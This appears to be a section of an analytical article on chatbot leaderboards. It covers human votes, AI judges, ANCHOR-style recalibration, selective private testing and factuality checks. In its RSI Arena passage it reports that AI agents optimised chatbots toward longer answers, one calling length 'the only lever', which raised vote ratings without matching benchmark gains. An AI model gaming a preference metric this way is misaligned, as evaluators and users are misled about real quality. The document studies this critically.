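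*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) handles new models that have few or no votes. It uses 280,737 comparisons judged by both Arena's users and its reward model to measure how far the reward model's win rate for each of 73 earlier models was from the human win rate. These errors indicate how wrong the reward model may be about a new model, provided the new model resembles the earlier ones.

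Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tackle the same problem in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, with a formula much like the two-term one:

P(judge prefers i to j) = σ(c·(θᵢ − θⱼ) + h)

h is a bias that depends on features such as length and formatting, and c is the judge's sensitivity to the gap between the two models' human ratings, θᵢ and θⱼ. The method, ANCHOR, learns c and h from older models and then estimates a new model's human rating from AI verdicts alone. On Arena data it had the smallest errors of the methods that Zhou and colleagues compared. They also show that no number of AI verdicts can remove the uncertainty in the human ratings themselves.

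However, c measures sensitivity to human ratings, not to quality. A judge that ignores style and responds fully to quality would have log-odds of Δq for any pair, while the voters' log-odds are 0.1Δq + 0.3Δs. If each model's quality and style are constant, ANCHOR fits this judge with c = 10 and h = −3Δs, which looks like a heavy bias against well-presented answers. For our pair, the judge's log-odds are 1 and h is 3. ANCHOR subtracts the bias and divides by c, which gives (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2, or 45.0%. This matches the voters' log-odds, so the correction has replaced the judge's correct verdict with the voters' wrong one.

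### What is a vote supposed to measure?

Whether that is a fault depends on what the leaderboard is for. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena describes its leaderboard as showing "which AI models people genuinely prefer" and welcomes models that optimise for the preferences of millions. On this view the leaderboard should measure preference, and no chatbot can be too capable for voters to judge, just as no novel can be too good for readers to know whether they enjoyed it. Recalibrating an AI judge towards human votes is then right, including in the worked example.

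The term "silver standard", used by Dubois and colleagues, implies that votes are an imperfect measure of quality. If so, they can't anchor an AI-judged leaderboard where voters no longer see the difference in quality. An intermediate view is that votes are a good anchor for some prompts and voters but a poor one for others.

The three positions differ on how to treat a vote that the voter would change after learning of an error. Someone who prefers a warm cover letter to a stiff one will probably still prefer it after hearing advice on style. But if a voter chose an answer because they believed its claim that a 9-inch round cake pan equals a 9-by-13-inch one, they would want to change their vote after following that advice. Even a leaderboard of preferences therefore has a reason to correct the vote.

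RSI Arena compares human votes with other measures. In September and October 2026, Huang and colleagues had ten frontier models, working as autonomous agents, each train the same small base model into a chatbot for six days. Visitors then compared the ten chatbots in blind battles, and the researchers tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks. For each chatbot, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's own trained version it had closed on each of 12 tests, and used the median as a summary score. The table shows how well several measures matched the ranking from human ratings.

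| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench (AI judge, chat prompts) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (AI judge, chat prompts) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of the chatbot's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition maths) | −0.30 |

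The correlation of 0.73 shows that people broadly preferred the more capable chatbots. The research group Epoch AI found the same median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, though its models span a wider range of ability, which raises such figures. But the figure for human preference comes from only ten chatbots, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

WildBench's 0.95 correlation with human votes can't show that its AI judge and the voters both recognised quality. Answer length alone reached 0.78, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. If the judge and the voters both like thorough answers, they would agree closely whether or not those answers were right.

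In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings, with style control, fell from 0.72 to 0.30, which could be chance with ten chatbots. Gains in one were also unrelated to gains in the other (−0.19), which is stronger evidence that the two measures diverged. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's model but only 4 points on benchmarks, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever". Another chose prompts and saved versions of its chatbot using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with votes about as well as length alone did.

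Length does not fully explain the results, since one chatbot gained 98 points without writing more. Longer answers were probably better in some cases too, because a 61-token reply leaves a lot out. The benchmarks also missed things that mattered to people. The best chatbot on AIME scored 66.7, against 21.7 for NVIDIA's model, but placed eighth of ten with voters. The top scorer was trained on long reasoning and sometimes used up its limit before it reached an answer, so visitors got a short or forced reply, which they were right to dislike.

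All ten chatbots were far weaker than the frontier models of 2026, so visitors had probably not reached the limit of what they could judge. Votes and benchmarks still disagreed, so a gap between the two does not by itself show that voters can no longer judge the models. The result best fits the middle position. Votes reflected whether an answer was complete and usable but hardly reflected mathematical ability.

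The most direct evidence on current frontier models comes from Arena. In July 2026, it had AI search agents check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. About 87% were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more truthful, and Arena calls preference and factual accuracy "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models by votes would lose rating points if accuracy counted. Google's models became more popular over the past year or so without becoming more accurate, and Gemini 2.5 remains Google's most factual series.

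This is strong evidence against treating votes as a measure of correctness, but weaker evidence about voters' ability to judge it. A chatbot that refuses to answer makes no false claims but deserves to lose, and the AI systems that check the claims also make mistakes. Arena reports the relationship across models, but it would be more useful to know how often voters chose an answer with false claims over one whose claims were true. Still, Arena, the company that most clearly defends preference as the target, no longer relies on preference alone. It launched the ranking because some aspects of quality are "difficult for humans to evaluate".

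### When labs aim for votes

An anchor also becomes less useful if companies learn to influence it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best-known case that this had happened to Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million battles and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all battle data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models matters because the Bradley-Terry method compares them through shared opponents. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

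Arena rejected much of this. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that Singh and colleagues' simulated gains of 100 points or more had nothing to do with real Arena scores. By its own calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage vanishes as new votes arrive. A rough check gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high. That is small by 2025 standards, but twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Arena also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

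The two sides disagree more deeply about versions that really differ. Arena argues that private testing helps companies find their best model and that any substantial gain must reflect real improvement. That is true if the version voters like best is the best one. If voters reward length or tone, private testing helps companies find the version that benefits most from those preferences.

Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result doesn't show an effect on its own leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. That is correct, but the result is a problem for AI-judged leaderboards. Training on data from the human leaderboard more than doubled the score on the AI-judged one, so the close agreement between them doesn't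 independently confirm that either measures quality.

Companies have since said openly that they tune for votes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that the released Llama 4 had no such tuning, "so it's further down", as Willison quoted on 1 May 2025. In October 2026, Arena reported that training with five million of its users' votes, combined with explicit quality criteria, had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard. This is hardly a problem for pictures, where pleasing people is most of the task, but using the same method for medical answers would require checking whether they had become more accurate.

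### Expert votes and planted errors

Counting only voters who know the subject could help, since votes on expert prompts separated models that ordinary votes could not, but there are few such votes. Detecting a 10-point lead takes about 9,500 decisive votes. If 5.5% of prompts are expert ones, collecting that many expert votes would take some 173,000 decisive battles between the same two models. Smaller leaderboards are already imprecise. Sargent and colleagues point out that on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026, the votes were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

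AI verdicts add little to expert votes. Kimi K3's verdicts matched 59.0% of votes on expert prompts, and Gemma 4 31B's matched 66.4%. If wins and losses are evenly split, unlimited verdicts would help only as much as collecting about 3% more votes for Kimi K3 and 12% more for Gemma 4 31B.

Hired experts bring different problems. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess AI answers to executives' decision tasks, notes that another group of experts would produce different numbers. The original experts are no longer available, so adding newer models is impractical without repeating the whole study. A live leaderboard needs comparable judgements every time a company releases a model.

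Researchers could measure voters' sensitivity, instead of assuming it, by planting errors. They would take a correct answer, change one fact or one line of code, and show voters both versions in an ordinary battle. Because the two versions have the same style, the share of votes for the correct one gives a·Δq. A share of 73% means a·Δq = 1, and a share of 50% means that voters can't see the error. About 200 decisive votes would be enough to detect a true share of 60%, so a site could run the test separately for medicine, law and programming.

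RSI Arena included the crudest version of this test, an off-topic answer, and in its second round voters passed 161 of 167 such checks. Nobody appears to have tried the test on Arena with subtle errors planted in frontier models' answers. Voters might do better on it than in real battles, because a planted error may clash with the rest of the answer, whereas a model's own mistakes usually come with reasoning that supports them. Arena would also have to tell voters afterwards which answer was false. Even so, the results would show where votes can serve as an anchor, and giving an AI judge the same pairs would show whether it misses the same errors.

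### Reference models and a separate acceptability vote

Keeping some models unchanged for years gives a leaderboard a fixed reference for measuring progress. Without one, a chatbot can appear to improve because its opponents got worse. RSI Arena's two rounds had different visitors, questions and chatbots, so it used NVIDIA's model as the link between them and measured each chatbot's progress as the change in its distance from that model. Reference models would also reduce the damage that Singh and colleagues describe from retired models.

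References have to be replaced from time to time, though. A reference 400 points behind the leaders loses 91% of its battles against them, and a vote in one of those battles gives only about a third as much information about ratings as a vote in an even match. More importantly, a reference keeps the scale steady but can't reveal an error that voters overlook in every model.

The same limit applies to Chen and colleagues' proposal for a separate vote on acceptability, which would keep rising rejections out of the ratings. But if voters can't call a tie when picking the better answer, those who can't tell the answers apart may go by presentation. On hard prompts, this could give style more influence over the ranking, and a button for "I can't judge this" would be more useful than an extra vote. The button would also show which subjects visitors can't judge.

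### Questions with known answers

The remaining option is to correct the judge with labels that don't come from voters. The prediction-powered formula works for any trustworthy label Y, so a developer can replace votes with the results of program tests or checked maths answers. This moves the judge's scores towards correctness, but only for prompts of that kind. Applying the same correction to legal advice would mean assuming that the judge makes the same errors there.

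Arena's factuality ranking combines human votes with factual checks. For each battle, it compares the average probability that each answer's claims are true and turns the difference into a fractional win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. The ratings are those that best fit both the votes and the factual results, with a default weight of 25% on the factual results. With only two models, the combined share is roughly a weighted average. In the worked example, where voters give the better model 45.0%, it would have to win 65% of the factual comparisons to tie. At a weight of 50%, it would need only 55%.

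No data can determine the right weight for accuracy, because it expresses how much accuracy matters relative to everything else people want. Arena lets visitors change the weight, which is better than hiding the choice. But AI agents do the fact-checking, so it is also limited, and they may make some of the same mistakes as the models they check. Arena adjusts the agents' probabilities using claims already known to be true or false, which corrects overconfidence on average but doesn't catch every mistake.

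Benchmarks with answer keys avoid this circularity, but they cover a narrower range of tasks, and RSI Arena's maths results show that some of these benchmarks have little to do with what visitors ask for. Chandra and colleagues (2026) also found in *TheoPhysEval* that even answer keys written by experts can be wrong.

An answer key with errors has a ceiling, as an AI judge does. If 4% of its answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 96%, and a model that repeats the key's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them. Among models that are right 98% of the time, most of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the key. Experts can find many of these by rechecking the answers marked wrong, but correcting them can only raise a model's score. To find mistakes that the model and the key share, experts would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.
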